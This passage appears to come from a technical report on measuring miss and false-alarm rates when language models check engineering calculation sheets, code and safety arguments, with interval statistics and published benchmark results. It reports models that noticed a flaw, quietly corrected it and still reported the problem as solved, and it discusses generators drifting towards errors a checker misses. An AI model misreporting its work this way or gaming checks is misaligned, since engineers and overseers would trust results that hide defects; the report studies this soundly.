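The invented checker missed 2 of 10 defective sheets, an estimated miss rate of 20%. The 95% Clopper-Pearson (exact binomial) interval, which gives the range of true rates compatible with that count, runs from 2.5% to 56%. It also flagged 19 of 190 sound sheets, and the interval for its false alarm rate is much narrower, from 6% to 15%. The team checked 200 sheets but still knows very little about the miss rate, because only the 10 defective sheets could produce a miss.

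The calculation is simplest when the checker misses nothing. If its true miss rate is p and its misses are independent, the chance of no misses among n defects is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. With 29 defects and no misses, the bound is 9.8%, so 29 is the fewest defects needed to show a miss rate below 10%. Showing a rate below 1% takes 299, and each miss raises the number required in either case.

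| Misses in the test | Defects needed to show a miss rate below 10% | Defects needed to show a miss rate below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 628 |

The team has to choose the number of defects before the test. If it keeps adding defects after a miss until the overall result looks good enough, the 95% no longer holds. The 95% means that a checker with a true miss rate of 10% or more would do this well in at most one test in 20. It is not the probability that this checker's true miss rate is below 10%.

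At a defect rate of 5%, about 580 ordinary sheets would contain 29 defects, and about 6,000 would contain 299. Somebody would also have to find all those defects by other means, which is why most teams will need seeded ones. The requirement applies separately to each class for which the team wants a bound, so five classes need 145 defects to show a rate below 10% in each. Severe defects are usually the scarcest. Five critical defects without a miss are still compatible with a miss rate of 45%. (The 3/n shortcut would give 60%, because it is rough for small numbers.)

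Other intervals give slightly different answers. The common textbook method adds and subtracts a margin based on the normal distribution. If the checker misses nothing in a test, that margin is zero, as if the checker were perfect. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) shows by simulation that such intervals fail on small tests, and recommends the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also favours Wilson for pass-or-fail data, along with the Bayesian Jeffreys interval.

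The Clopper-Pearson interval seems the better choice for a safety claim because it is more cautious. Under a one-sided Wilson bound, 25 defects without a miss would count as showing a miss rate below 10%, but a checker that misses exactly 10% of defects would pass that test 7% of the time. Published intervals are usually two-sided, which raises the Clopper-Pearson upper limit for 29 defects without a miss to 11.9%.

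#### Repeated runs are not new defects

Running the checker ten times on each of 30 defects produces 300 verdicts, but 300 would be the right number to put into the formula only if a second run on the same defect were as uncertain as a run on a new one. When Mahmud drew five verdicts per circuit from each of three models at a temperature of 0.7, all five agreed in 93–94% of cases.

Farrag's results show how much this matters. One reviewer looked three times for each of 141 decisions missing from the documents, which makes 423 verdicts. It found 79 of the omissions every time, 43 never and 19 in some runs only. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives the usual correction for grouped data, which is to divide the number of verdicts by

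1 + (m − 1) × ICC

where m is the number of verdicts per group. ICC, the intraclass correlation, measures how strongly verdicts in the same group resemble each other, and it equals 1 when they always agree. Farrag's counts imply an ICC of about 0.81, so the 423 verdicts are worth about 160 independent ones, barely more than the 141 omissions. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) measured values from 0.59 to 0.95 on a programming benchmark. If a checker behaved similarly, the 300 verdicts on 30 defects would be worth between 31 and 48.

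Repeated runs still help separate defects the model always misses from those it misses by chance. A simple, cautious rule for calculating the bound is to count a defect as missed if any run missed it, and to set n to the number of distinct defects. By that rule, Farrag's reviewer missed 62 of 141 omissions (44%), compared with an average miss rate of 38% per run.

Defects from the same document can form groups too. If ten of the seeds are in sheets based on one template, a model that misreads the template may miss all ten. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark of how sensitive model judges are to wording, had groups of items that came from the same source record. Recalculating with the records as groups changed none of its conclusions. An earlier version of that analysis had wrongly treated two of the four tasks as ungrouped, because it inferred the groups from the items' names. A team can avoid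 this mistake by recording the source of each defect when it builds the test.

The binomial calculation treats the defects in the test as a random sample of those the checker will meet, but seeded defects are only the ones an engineer thought of. The bound therefore holds only for defects like those in the test, and no interval corrects for an unrepresentative set. Tan adds that the bound holds only for the configuration the team tested.

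### When the answer key is wrong

When a model and the answer key disagree, the answer key may be wrong. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark in which AI coding agents repair old software or rebuild engineering programs from a specification, and hidden programs grade the results. Liu and colleagues found 28 defects in the grading programs and related material, of which 24 rejected correct work and 2 accepted incorrect work. They had at first blamed the model in all but one of the 28 cases. The graders were ordinary programs that used numerical comparisons and formal proofs, so the defects did not come from a language model's unstable verdicts.

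Several of their methods for finding such defects would also work on a set of calculation sheets. They solved each case by the method the specification prescribes and found four tolerances that this method could not meet. They also investigated cases where several models agreed on an answer that differed from the key. For example, three models had produced identical foreign-currency figures, and the key included a scale factor that the specification never defined.

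Agreement among models is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't settle which answer is right. In another case, four candidates agreed on a value that differed from the answer key, and the key was correct. The grading program measured a polygon's area by a different convention from the one used for the key.

One error lasted because the team checked the reference program against answers the program itself had produced, so the two always matched. A test of calculation sheets has the same weakness if its answers come from the company's standard spreadsheet. Liu and colleagues recommend working out some answers by hand.

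Even a few wrong labels can distort a miss rate, since misses are rare. Mahmud found six "buggy" circuits that were equivalent to the correct ones and had failed only because of quirks in the simulator. These six, out of 120 pairs, accounted for half of all the apparent misses. Some of them also made most models appear to miss 30–50% of the bugs from one source.

In other disputes, the requirement does not settle the answer. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) classed 44 of 57 disputed cases from a code-auditing test as ones where the written specification left the expected value open. The raters were language models, and one of them had run the research, so the exact figure deserves some caution. To handle such cases, a team can have an engineer work through the sheet without having seen the answer key. It should do the same for a sample of sheets on which the model and the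 key agree, because correcting the key only where they disagree can raise the model's score but never lower it.

### Familiar answers and toy cases

A test can be too easy even if its answer key is correct. In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Lehman (2025) of NASA's Langley Research Center looked for evidence that language models can help with assurance arguments, which explain why a system is safe enough and cite the supporting evidence. They found 14 works on the subject, eight of which described a study of how well the models performed.

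Four studies tested a model on the notation for such arguments, for example by asking which elements a goal structure contains. The answers are in manuals available online, so a correct answer shows that the model can reproduce a manual, not that it can find a gap in a real argument.

Six works tested whether a model could reproduce parts of human-written arguments, or defeaters, which are reasons to doubt an argument. In one, a model proposed defeaters for 58 propositions about the Large Hadron Collider, and human assessors judged that it had completely identified more than half of the known defeaters. Graydon and Lehman point out that the examples in these six works came from papers older than the models' training cut-off, so a model might have been repeating text from its training data. The examples were also small and academic, and lacked much of what aviation standards require of a real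 project. Some works compared models or prompts with each other, which can show which one is best but not that it is good enough.

In May 2025, they concluded that there was no evidence of an ability that would carry over to full safety arguments in any domain. Models have improved since then, but newer models have also had more opportunity to train on the published examples, so the objection still applies to any test that uses them.

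The team can avoid most of these problems by testing with its own unpublished defects in full-size documents. If it has to use published material, it can check for memorisation by changing the names. Liu and colleagues did this in a test where models had to rebuild a deleted software module. With the names changed, the rebuilt code was much less similar to the original, but no model's pass rate fell, which suggests that the models had not depended on recalling the text.

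Graydon and Lehman also ask what a model should be more effective than, and their candidates include people working unaided and people using a checklist of common defeaters. For calculation sheets, the comparison is with the engineers who check them now, so the team should give those engineers the same test, also without the answers. Using the same sheets also shows which defects the engineers and the model both miss, which can't be determined from two separate miss rates.

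## What tests on engineering documents and code have found

Published tests cannot replace a team's own tests, but they show which errors to expect from a language model on different kinds of engineering work. The most reliable results are for code, because some properties of code are exactly defined and have a reliable answer key. Testing models on requirements and safety arguments is harder because engineers may disagree about whether something is a defect.

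### Memory errors in C programs

C programs manage memory directly, so a mistake can make a program write past the end of an array or use memory it has already released. The Competition on Software Verification (SV-COMP) tests tools that automatically search for such errors or prove that there are none. Each task consists of a program, a property to check and the expected answer. The 2026 competition had 36,402 tasks in C and gave each tool 15 minutes of processor time per task (Beyer and Strejček, 2026, *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB*).

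Li and Song ran four language models on 2,786 of these tasks, which cover memory errors, memory leaks and integer overflow. Their system, NLForge, splits a program into functions, starting with those that call no others and working up to their callers. For each function, the model writes a short summary in plain language of the memory the function reserves, releases and fills in, and of what its callers must guarantee, for instance that a pointer still refers to valid memory. The model then checks each function using the summaries of the functions it calls, without rereading their code. Conventional tools divide large programs in a similar way, but they use formal statements that a program can check, whereas in NLForge only the language model judges whether a summary is right.

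#### Which errors were the misses?

Li and Song use "positive" in contradictory ways, so their paper leaves unclear whether Claude Sonnet 4.6's misses were its 4 false negatives or its 354 false positives. They took their figures for three conventional tools from the competition's results, and for one of these tools, Symbiotic, they list two false negatives and no false positives. In those results, Beyer and Strejček list two wrong proofs and no false alarms for Symbiotic in the memory-safety category. A wrong proof is an unsafe program that the tool declared safe, so false negatives must be misses, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had 4 of them.

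The competition's scoring provides a second check, because a correct proof earns two points and a correctly found violation earns one. Another tool, UAutomizer, scored a total of 3,965 points in the six memory-safety subcategories, according to the results page of SV-COMP's *15th Competition on Software Verification* (2026). It solved 2,226 tasks in these subcategories and got none wrong, so it must have proved 1,739 programs safe and found 487 violations. Li and Song credit it with 891 "true negatives" on a single family of programs. That is far more than the 487 violations it found in total, so these can hardly be violations and must be safe programs that UAutomizer proved safe.

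| Tool | Unsafe programs passed (of 1,266) | Safe programs flagged (of 1,520) | Undecided (of 2,786) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 (0.3%) | 354 (23%) | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 165 (13%) | 230 (15%) | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, compressed to run locally | 85 (7%) | 330 (22%) | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 106 (8%) | 424 (28%) | 0 |
| CPAchecker | 0 | 0 | 247 |
| Symbiotic | 2 | 0 | 301 |
| UAutomizer | 0 | 0 | 895 |

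Sonnet 4.6 therefore missed 0.3% of the unsafe programs, not 23%. If the tasks were independent, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate would be about 0.7%. But many of the programs are variations on a template, so the real uncertainty is larger.

#### Where the false alarms came from

About two thirds of the tasks come from Juliet, a collection of synthetic programs in which the error is mostly easy to see within a short stretch of code. Sonnet 4.6 missed none of the unsafe Juliet programs and flagged 11% of the safe ones. Among programs that build linked lists, arrays and similar structures, it flagged 44% of the safe ones, and 251 of its 506 flags were wrong. In these programs, several pointers may refer to the same block of memory, and the model has to work out from the source text which part of the program must release it. GPT-5.4 also raised most of its false alarms on these programs,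 but its miss rate was between 13% and 15% for every family of programs.

CPAchecker decided all 1,849 Juliet tasks correctly, so a language model can't improve on its results there. CPAchecker left 246 of the 828 data-structure tasks undecided, and 91 of those 246 programs were unsafe. Sonnet 4.6 missed only 4 unsafe programs across all 828 tasks, so it must have flagged at least 87 of the 91. An engineer who already runs CPAchecker could therefore use the model to look for bugs in the programs that CPAchecker can't decide. The model would also raise many false alarms, and its pass would not prove that a program is safe.

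The competition deducts 32 points for a wrong proof and 16 for a false alarm, but none for "unknown". Under these rules, and without the competition's weighting of categories, CPAchecker would score 3,904 on Li and Song's tasks and Sonnet 4.6 would score −2,198, almost entirely because of its false alarms. GPT-5.4 would score −5,279, with more than half of its deductions coming from misses. A tool that always answered "unknown" would score zero, higher than both models. These penalties make sense for tools whose users want a proof, but they are too harsh for a tool used as an extra check.

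#### How much the set-up mattered

Li and Song also gave three of the models whole programs in a single prompt, on a slightly smaller set of tasks. On the data-structure programs, switching from whole programs to NLForge's summaries reduced the number of unsafe programs Sonnet 4.6 missed from 13 to 6, but raised its false alarms from 110 to 206. The compressed Qwen model's misses fell from 130 to 57, while its false alarms rose from 42 to 139. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite got worse with the summaries, and its misses rose from 26 to 65. Li and Song warn that if a summary leaves out a condition, the mistake can spread to every function that relies on that summary. Splitting the work into smaller pieces is not automatically safer, so a team that changes how it divides the material has to measure both error rates again.

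The comparison with conventional tools is a little unfair to the language models, because teams that enter the competition can run their tools on the tasks beforehand and fix any errors. Even so, no conventional tool is perfect. Across all C tasks, UAutomizer gave 3 wrong proofs and 7 false alarms, while CPAchecker gave no wrong proofs and 4 false alarms but solved only 21,632 of the 36,402 tasks. The language models may also have had an advantage, since the programs and their expected answers are public and could have been in the training data. Li and Song tested none of the newer models from Anthropic or OpenAI, which may well do better.

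### Code against written requirements

The carmaker NIO built its pair of model-based programs for defects that can be recognised only by comparing code with its requirement, such as adding two numbers that should be multiplied. Conventional analysers don't read requirements, though they can still look for memory errors, which are errors whatever the program is for.

Zhou and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 for both programs. The program that turns requirements into rules gave different results on repeated runs, even at temperature zero, so they ran it up to three times and merged the rules. They checked the rules extracted from the WiFi security requirements by hand and found none that were incorrect. They did not check for missing rules, because an exhaustive search would have taken too long. This omission matters because the second program checks the code only against the extracted rules,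 so it will not check for any requirement the first program missed.

The tool flagged the 75 issues among 222 items in an analysis that covered more than the WiFi requirements. Zhou and colleagues don't report how many of those issues engineers confirmed. The results don't show that a third of the requirements were defective, or that the tool found every defective one.

In the code, the tool reported eight findings. Zhou and colleagues saw no false alarms among those they inspected, although a few cases were disputable because nobody had recorded which code implemented which requirement. Even if all eight were correct, that result would be compatible with a true share of false findings as high as 31%. The developers fixed the one high-priority fault among the findings.

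Such findings can be hard to score. In one example, the car's WiFi hotspot was required to switch off when the system was "not in use", but the requirement did not define the phrase. The code switched the hotspot off after certain local signs of inactivity, without checking the state of the whole system. The first program marked the requirement as uncertain, and the second reported a mismatch with high confidence. Zhou and colleagues treat this as a defect in the requirement, not the code. A team that counts only coding errors would record the flag as a false alarm, even though it led to something worth fixing.

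Zhou and colleagues also report that the tool could verify more than half of the requirements that NIO could previously evaluate only by testing. This figure shows how widely the tool applies, but without a miss rate it doesn't justify dropping any of those tests. Zhou and colleagues themselves present the tool as an addition to testing, and the results are encouraging for that use because the findings apparently wasted little of anyone's time.

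### Structural and mechanical calculations

A calculation can be correct at every step and still describe something that can't exist. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it as solved* (Yang and Wang, 2026) tests whether models notice this, using 30 pairs of mechanics problems. Each pair contains a valid problem and a version made physically impossible by changing a single value or assumption, for example by loading a beam beyond the point at which it collapses or spinning a turbine disk faster than the speed at which it bursts. Two independent methods confirmed each numerical answer to one part in a million, which avoids most problems with faulty answer keys.

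In the main runs, Yang and Wang asked each model to solve the problem without warning it that the problem might be flawed. The model had to finish with the status "solved" or "cannot solve". They counted a model as rejecting a problem if it chose "cannot solve" or withheld a required answer. Rejecting an impossible problem was correct, and rejecting its valid twin was a false alarm.

In one pair, a 7.8-metre beam rests on a bed that can push up on it but not pull it down. The beam carries one load near the middle and a much heavier one towards the right, and together they lift the left end by about 3.5 millimetres. A gauge at the left end shows this rise in the valid problem, but in the impossible one it shows that the end has dropped by 2.84 millimetres. GPT-6 Astra answered "cannot solve" and pointed out the contradiction. Claude Fable 5.1 also pointed it out, but then ignored the gauge,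 calculated the lift and reported the problem as solved. Claude Sonnet 5 took the reading as proof that the end had stayed down. Claude Haiku 4.5 used the false reading in its calculation.

Models differed widely in how many of the 30 impossible problems they rejected. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 rejected all of them, but Claude Opus 4.8 rejected only 7, Sonnet 5 only 3 and Haiku 4.5 only 2. Skill at solving problems did not reliably predict skill at rejecting impossible ones. On a separate set of 25 valid problems, GPT-5.5 solved 16 and Opus 4.8 solved 19, yet GPT-5.5 rejected 28 of the impossible problems, four times as many as Opus 4.8. A team that chooses its checker by engineering exam scores could easily choose the wrong model.

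False alarms were rare except from the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. It rejected 10 of the impossible problems but also 14 of the valid ones, always on the ground that the calculation was too difficult to do by hand. Without the valid twins, this model would have appeared to find a third of the flaws. The other 13 models named the planted flaw in 275 of their 279 rejections.

#### Noticing a flaw without reporting it

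Three recent models, Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5, together failed to reject 12 of 90 impossible problems, though all 12 replies mentioned the flaw. In 11 of them, the model corrected the problem, answered the corrected version and reported the original as solved. Six of the 11 replies disclosed the correction in the field reserved for the model's reasons, and the other five only in the surrounding text. An automatic check that read only the status would have recorded "solved" in every case.

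A model that checks calculation sheets could do the same. Suppose it notices that a load is in pounds-force, converts it to newtons, finds that the bracket is still strong enough and passes the sheet. Its conclusion about the bracket is right, but the wrong load stays on the sheet, and another engineer may copy it into a calculation with less margin. The instructions should therefore require the model to flag any sheet where it needs to change a value. The software should also send the model's full explanation to a person if it mentions a correction.

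Older models failed in less useful ways. In 14 of the 30 impossible problems, Sonnet 5 ran a check that could have revealed the flaw but drew the wrong conclusion from it. Opus 4.8 mentioned the flaw in 8 of its misses, and in 5 of those it still gave figures for a state that could not exist. For example, it calculated the bending moment left in a beam under a load that would already have made it collapse.

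Yang and Wang retested four models from one provider after changing the reply for impossible problems from "cannot solve" to "flawed" and asking the models to name and explain the defect. Three of the four rejected significantly more impossible problems, but three also solved fewer valid ones.

#### Limits of the test

Thirty rejections out of 30 is still compatible with a miss rate of 9.5%, and even that bound is optimistic because the problems come from only five families. Good results on these hard problems also did not fully carry over to simpler ones. On 20 impossible problems that each involved a single standard topic, Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 together missed 23 of 60 (38%), compared with 13% on the harder set. They mentioned the flaw in 11 of those 23 replies.

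Every planted flaw makes the problem impossible, but many real mistakes do not. A stress of 30 megapascals in the steel bracket is possible, and only the supplier's data sheet shows that it is wrong. A model could reject every impossible problem and still miss the confusion between pounds-force and newtons. Yang and Wang also used language models to judge which replies mentioned the flaw, and no person checked those judgements, but the rejection counts do not depend on them.

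Models that write engineering simulations often produce defects that don't stop the simulation from running. *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026) tested this with computer models of mechanical systems. Averaged over the eight best open-weight language models, 9.9% of tasks produced nothing that the simulation software could run. Another 17.1% produced something that ran but contained an error, such as a wrong physical property or a part that moved incorrectly. A check that accepted every simulation that ran would therefore miss nearly two thirds of the failures. More encouragingly for checking, the best proprietary model uncovered about as many human mistakes in the task descriptions and reference solutions as it made itself on two of the benchmark's levels. Its miss rate is unknown because nobody knows how many human mistakes remain.

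### Safety arguments and hazard analyses

An assurance case is the full written argument that a system is safe enough. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) notes that the one for an air traffic control system may exceed 500 pages and refer to almost 400 other documents. It also notes that human reviewers who face this much material may check the presentation instead of the argument.

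Yu and colleagues worked with cases in a common graphical notation, in which a claim about the whole system rests on smaller claims and these rest on evidence such as test results. They turned established review criteria into explicit rules, put the rules into prompts, and had GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash review cases from healthcare, automotive engineering and computing. DeepSeek-R1 did best, followed by GPT-4.1. The models found and described some real weaknesses, but they also made things up and wrote comments too general to help a developer much. Yu and colleagues conclude that models can assist human reviewers but can't yet replace them.

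Yu and colleagues' numerical measures were coherence, usefulness and informativeness, none of which shows how often the models missed a weakness. A review could be clear and informative about nine weaknesses but miss a tenth, such as a lack of evidence for the claim that the brakes still work after a power failure. Measuring this would require removing evidence from sound cases, or weakening steps in the argument, and counting how many of the changes the model missed. The four models are also well behind current ones, so the study may understate what a model can do now. It is still some of the more direct evidence on this task, because the models had to review arguments rather than only answer questions about the notation.

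Hazard analyses are difficult to test for a related reason. Each one produces a list, and often the worst defect is a missing entry. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), engineers consider what would happen if there were more of each flow in a plant, less of it or none. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), they list the ways each part can fail and what would follow. In system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), they look for commands that would be dangerous if the controller gave them, withheld them or gave them at the wrong time. An FMEA of a brake valve, for example, might cover leaking and sticking shut but omit sticking open.

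A missing entry is harder to score than a wrong number, because the answer key needs a complete list of hazards. A second team could draw up its own list, but it might also overlook something. If the model then named a hazard that neither team had listed, an engineer would have to decide whether it was real or a false alarm. Farrag's test with design decisions missing from software documents gives some idea of how hard omissions are to find, since one reviewing set-up missed 38% of them per run. But missing failure modes are different enough from missing design decisions that the figure should not be applied to them.

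A team can roughly measure how well a model finds omissions by using a finished analysis that engineers trust. The team deletes some entries from a copy, asks the model what is missing and counts how many of the deleted entries it identifies. As with other seeded defects, the result would probably be too favourable.

### What models tend to miss, and which way they lean

In these tests, models did best when the evidence of a defect was compact and directly visible, as in the Juliet programs or a requirement that contradicts its own example. They did worse when they had to track relationships across a whole program, although Sonnet 4.6's errors there were mainly false alarms. *EngTrace* and Farrag's test showed that conceptual mistakes and omissions are also weak points. It is uncertain whether the newest models still have these weaknesses, because Yang and Wang found large differences between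 successive generations.

Some language models accept bad work, but others err mostly by rejecting good work. Sonnet 4.6 flagged 23% of safe C programs and passed only 0.3% of unsafe ones. In Jin and Chen's test, GPT-4o rejected more than a third of correct Python programs and accepted less than 4% of buggy ones. GPT-5.4's two error rates on the C programs were nearly equal. Sonnet 5, by contrast, accepted 27 of Yang and Wang's 30 impossible problems.

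The instructions may explain part of this. The models that flagged too much had to judge someone else's work, while Sonnet 5 had to solve a problem and received no hint that it might be flawed. The models and the material also differed, so comparing the studies can't prove that the instructions made a difference. Yang and Wang's retest is better evidence because they kept the same models and changed the form of the reply. Three of the four models then rejected more. Yang and Wang also cite earlier work in which models seldom objected to a false premise unless told to look for one. But asking for a judgement isn't always enough, since the judges in *EngTrace* were asked for one and still accepted most of the conceptual defects.

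Which way the model should lean depends on its role. A team should therefore choose the prompt to suit that role, and measure both error rates again if it changes the prompt for a new role.

A prompt can also bias the verdict by accident. *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of problems in statics (the study of forces in structures at rest), includes a test for this in which a model receives a correct solution and a message from a student who is sure that it contains a mistake. A team could do the same with sound calculation sheets, or try the reverse by adding a note to a defective sheet that a senior engineer has already approved it. Real documents often contain such hints in approval stamps, signatures and revision notes. If removing these marks changes the model's verdict, the team should strip them from the sheets before the model reads them.

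## Calculating how errors combine across checks

Once a team has measured a model's miss rate and false alarm rate, it can calculate how many defects would get through if the model worked alone, alongside an engineer or in an automatic loop. Most of the formulas assume that two checks miss defects independently. People and language models both tend to violate that assumption, and when they do, more defects get through than the formulas predict.

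The whole calculation uses one invented example. A design office has 1,000 calculation sheets, of which 20 are defective. An engineer misses 20% of the defects. A model misses 30% of the defects and flags 10% of the sound sheets. The example assumes, optimistically, that the engineer's miss rate stays at 20% when the model also checks. The report returns to this assumption later, when it discusses engineers' own checking.

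### The model as the only check

Let N be the number of sheets, d the defect rate, m the miss rate and f the false alarm rate. For the model alone:

true flags = N × d × (1 − m) = 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.7 = 14

false flags = N × (1 − d) × f = 1,000 × 0.98 × 0.1 = 98

defects passed = N × d × m = 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.3 = 6

Only 14 of the 112 flagged sheets (12.5%) are defective. The model passes 888 sheets, and 6 of those are defective, so a passed sheet has a 0.7% chance of being defective, compared with 2% before the check.

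A chance of 0.7% may sound acceptable, but engineers seldom rely on one sheet at a time. Suppose that the stress report for a landing gear contains 100 sheets. Each has a 0.6% chance (d × m) of having a defect that the model passes. For a package of k sheets:

chance of at least one passed defect = 1 − (1 − d × m)^k = 1 − 0.994^100 ≈ 45%

This calculation assumes that defects are scattered at random. If they cluster, for instance because ten sheets use the same faulty template, fewer packages contain a defect, but the affected packages contain several.

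### Adding the engineer

If a sheet goes forward only when the engineer and the model both pass it, a defect survives only when both miss it. With independent misses, their miss rates multiply:

defects left = N × d × m(engineer) × m(model) = 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 1.2

| Checks | Defects left, of 20 | Chance that a package of 100 sheets contains one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 87% |
| Model alone | 6 | 45% |
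| Engineer alone | 4 | 33% |
| Both, with independent misses | 1.2 | 11% |
| Both, if the model misses 60% of what the engineer misses | 2.4 | 21% |

The last row uses the same two checkers, with the same miss rates, as the row above it, but leaves twice as many defects. The reason is below, under shared errors.

The result also depends on how the office handles disagreement between checks. Suppose the office uses two models, each with the rates above and with independent errors. If either model's flag is enough to stop a sheet, the pair misses 9% of defects (m²) and flags 19% of sound sheets (1 − (1 − f)²). If both models must flag a sheet to stop it, the pair misses 51% of defects (1 − (1 − m)²) and flags 1% of sound sheets (f²). On the 1,000 sheets, the "either" rule leaves 1.8 defects and raises 186 false alarms, while the "both" rule leaves 10.2 defects and raises about 10 false alarms.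 A majority vote among three such models falls in between, with a miss rate of 22% and a false alarm rate of 3%.

Adding a second model can cut or raise misses by more than two thirds, depending on the rule for combining the two models' verdicts. A team that reports adding one has to say which rule it uses.

### Filtering out false alarms

Teams usually adopt the "both" rule by adding a second model as a filter, because engineers are tired of reading false alarms. If the second model has the same rates as the first, it keeps 9.8 of the first model's 14 true flags and 9.8 of its 98 false ones. Engineers now read about 20 flags instead of 112, and half of these are real. But the two models together miss 10.2 of the 20 defects, and few people would choose the rule if it were described as a way to miss half the defects.

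*MCeT* (Ahmed, Song and colleagues, 2025) measured this trade-off on real requirements. The tool compares written requirements with sequence diagrams, which show the messages that parts of a system exchange and their order. A language model, GPT-4o-mini in the main test, checks the whole diagram against the whole text, then each message in the diagram against the text, and finally each requirement against the diagram.

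The requirement-by-requirement check was the most reliable, so Ahmed and colleagues used it to filter the findings of the other two. They present those findings to the model as a "junior engineer's" work and the passed requirements as a "senior engineer's" judgement. The model then discards any finding that conflicts with a passed requirement.

Across 76 diagrams, the filter removed 211 false alarms and 158 real findings, so 43% of what it removed was real. The share of real findings in the tool's output rose from 72% to 81%, but their number fell by 14%, from 1,096 to 938. The 14% loss understates how often the filter was wrong, because 764 of the real findings came from the requirement check and never went through the filter. The filter removed 48% of the 332 real findings that did.

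In one case, a requirement had a patient navigate to a pharmacy's website, but the diagram showed the message going from the patient back to the patient. The message-by-message check caught this error. The requirement check missed it and passed the requirement because the message had the right name. The filter then discarded the correct finding because the requirement check was the more trusted of the two.

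The loss was smaller when measured against the 135 issues that experienced engineers had reported in the same diagrams, because several findings often described the same issue. The tool found 92 of these issues without the filter and 88 with it. However, the filter also removed 96 real findings that the engineers had not reported, which are the ones a team would want a second checker to find.

A better model does not necessarily make the filter safer. If a filter dismisses a share a of R real findings and a share b of F false ones, then

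real share of what it removes = aR / (aR + bF)

As the first check improves, F shrinks, and the filter has fewer false alarms to remove. Ahmed and colleagues reran the tool on eight diagrams with other models. With GPT-4o, 9 of the 11 findings that the filter removed were real, and with DeepSeek-R1, 30 of 40 were. These are small samples and older models, but the direction of the results matches the formula. Ahmed and colleagues suggest the unfiltered version for safety-critical systems and the filtered one for exploratory projects.

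### Regenerating work until the checker passes it

When a model both writes the sheets and checks them, a program can ask for a new sheet after each rejection. A sheet that passes on the fifth attempt has not necessarily gone through a strict selection, because the four earlier rejections were of different sheets.

Let p be the share of the generator's sheets that are wrong. On each attempt, the generator produces a wrong sheet that the checker passes with probability pm, and a correct sheet that the checker passes with probability (1 − p)(1 − f). Otherwise the checker rejects the sheet and the loop starts again with the same probabilities. Therefore

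wrong share of accepted work = pm / (pm + (1 − p)(1 − f))

With the model's rates (m = 0.3, f = 0.1), 7.7% of the accepted sheets are wrong if p is 0.2, and 57% if p is 0.8. The number of attempts does not appear in the formula, so more retries do not lower that share.

The check multiplies the odds that a sheet is wrong by m / (1 − f), which is one third here, whether the loop accepts the sheet on the first attempt or the tenth. Odds of 4 to 1 become 4 to 3.

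Retries do increase the number of wrong sheets that pass. Suppose the office needs 100 sheets and p is 0.8. Without retries, the checker passes 24 wrong sheets and 18 correct ones, and rejects 58, which a person can then rewrite. With unlimited retries, the checker eventually passes a sheet for all 100 tasks, and about 57 of those sheets are wrong. Retries therefore replace 58 known failures with about 25 correct sheets and 33 wrong ones that have passed the check.

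Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) introduced this argument against retrying in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They call a miss a "false positive". They had language models write short Python programs and checked them with the unit tests that come with each task. They then ran a much larger set of tests to find wrong programs that had passed. Weaker models produced such programs more often. For some of these models, even the programs that passed were correct less often than a single unchecked attempt by GPT-4o, so no number of retries could close the gap.

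#### Why later attempts are worse

The formula assumes that every task is equally hard for the generator. When some tasks are harder, the wrong share rises with each attempt. Stroebl and colleagues model this with two kinds of task. For Llama 3.1 8B, they treat 58% of tasks as easy, with an 87% success rate, and the other 42% as hard, with a 13% success rate. The tests pass every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones.

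Their equations then imply that 16% of programs accepted on the first attempt are wrong, rising to 42% on the second and 58% on the third. The share rises even though the tests are as good as before, because most of the easy tasks have left the loop, leaving mostly tasks that the generator can't do. With unlimited retries, 28% of all accepted programs are wrong, compared with 16% if the loop stops after one attempt.

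The best number of attempts depends on how much harm a wrong result does. In the experiments, if an accepted wrong program did four times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best number was five or fewer for all four models that Stroebl and colleagues plotted. If it did ten times as much harm, the best number in their theoretical version was zero for almost every model, so it was better not to use the generator at all. For a landing gear, the harm from an accepted wrong result seems to be far more than ten times the good from a correct one.

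The study is limited because its checker never rejected a correct program and all its tasks were small coding exercises, but the formula does not depend on the subject.

#### When the generator improves

A better generator lowers the error rate p but can also raise the checker's miss rate m, because a strong model's mistakes tend to be harder to spot. Gupta and Joshi report a study in which a checker without access to the right answers rejected 68% of a weak generator's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger one's, so its miss rate rose from 32% to 83%. If the generator is wrong 20% of the time and the checker has a false alarm rate of 10%, a miss rate of 83% means that 19% of the accepted answers are wrong, barely less than the 20% without a check.

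The same checker raised false alarms far more often on hard problems, rejecting 49% of the correct answers in the hardest quarter and 0.6% in the easiest. A loop therefore performs worse where the generator is weakest, because it discards about half of the few correct answers and keeps going.

A generator that is told why the checker rejected its work could also drift towards errors the checker misses. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which a program searched for wrong software patches that would pass a benchmark's tests. It succeeded on 18.4% of the sampled tasks with one attempt and on 28.5% when it could keep trying. A generator used to fix a sheet isn't searching for errors that will pass, so these figures illustrate the risk but don't estimate its size in engineering work.

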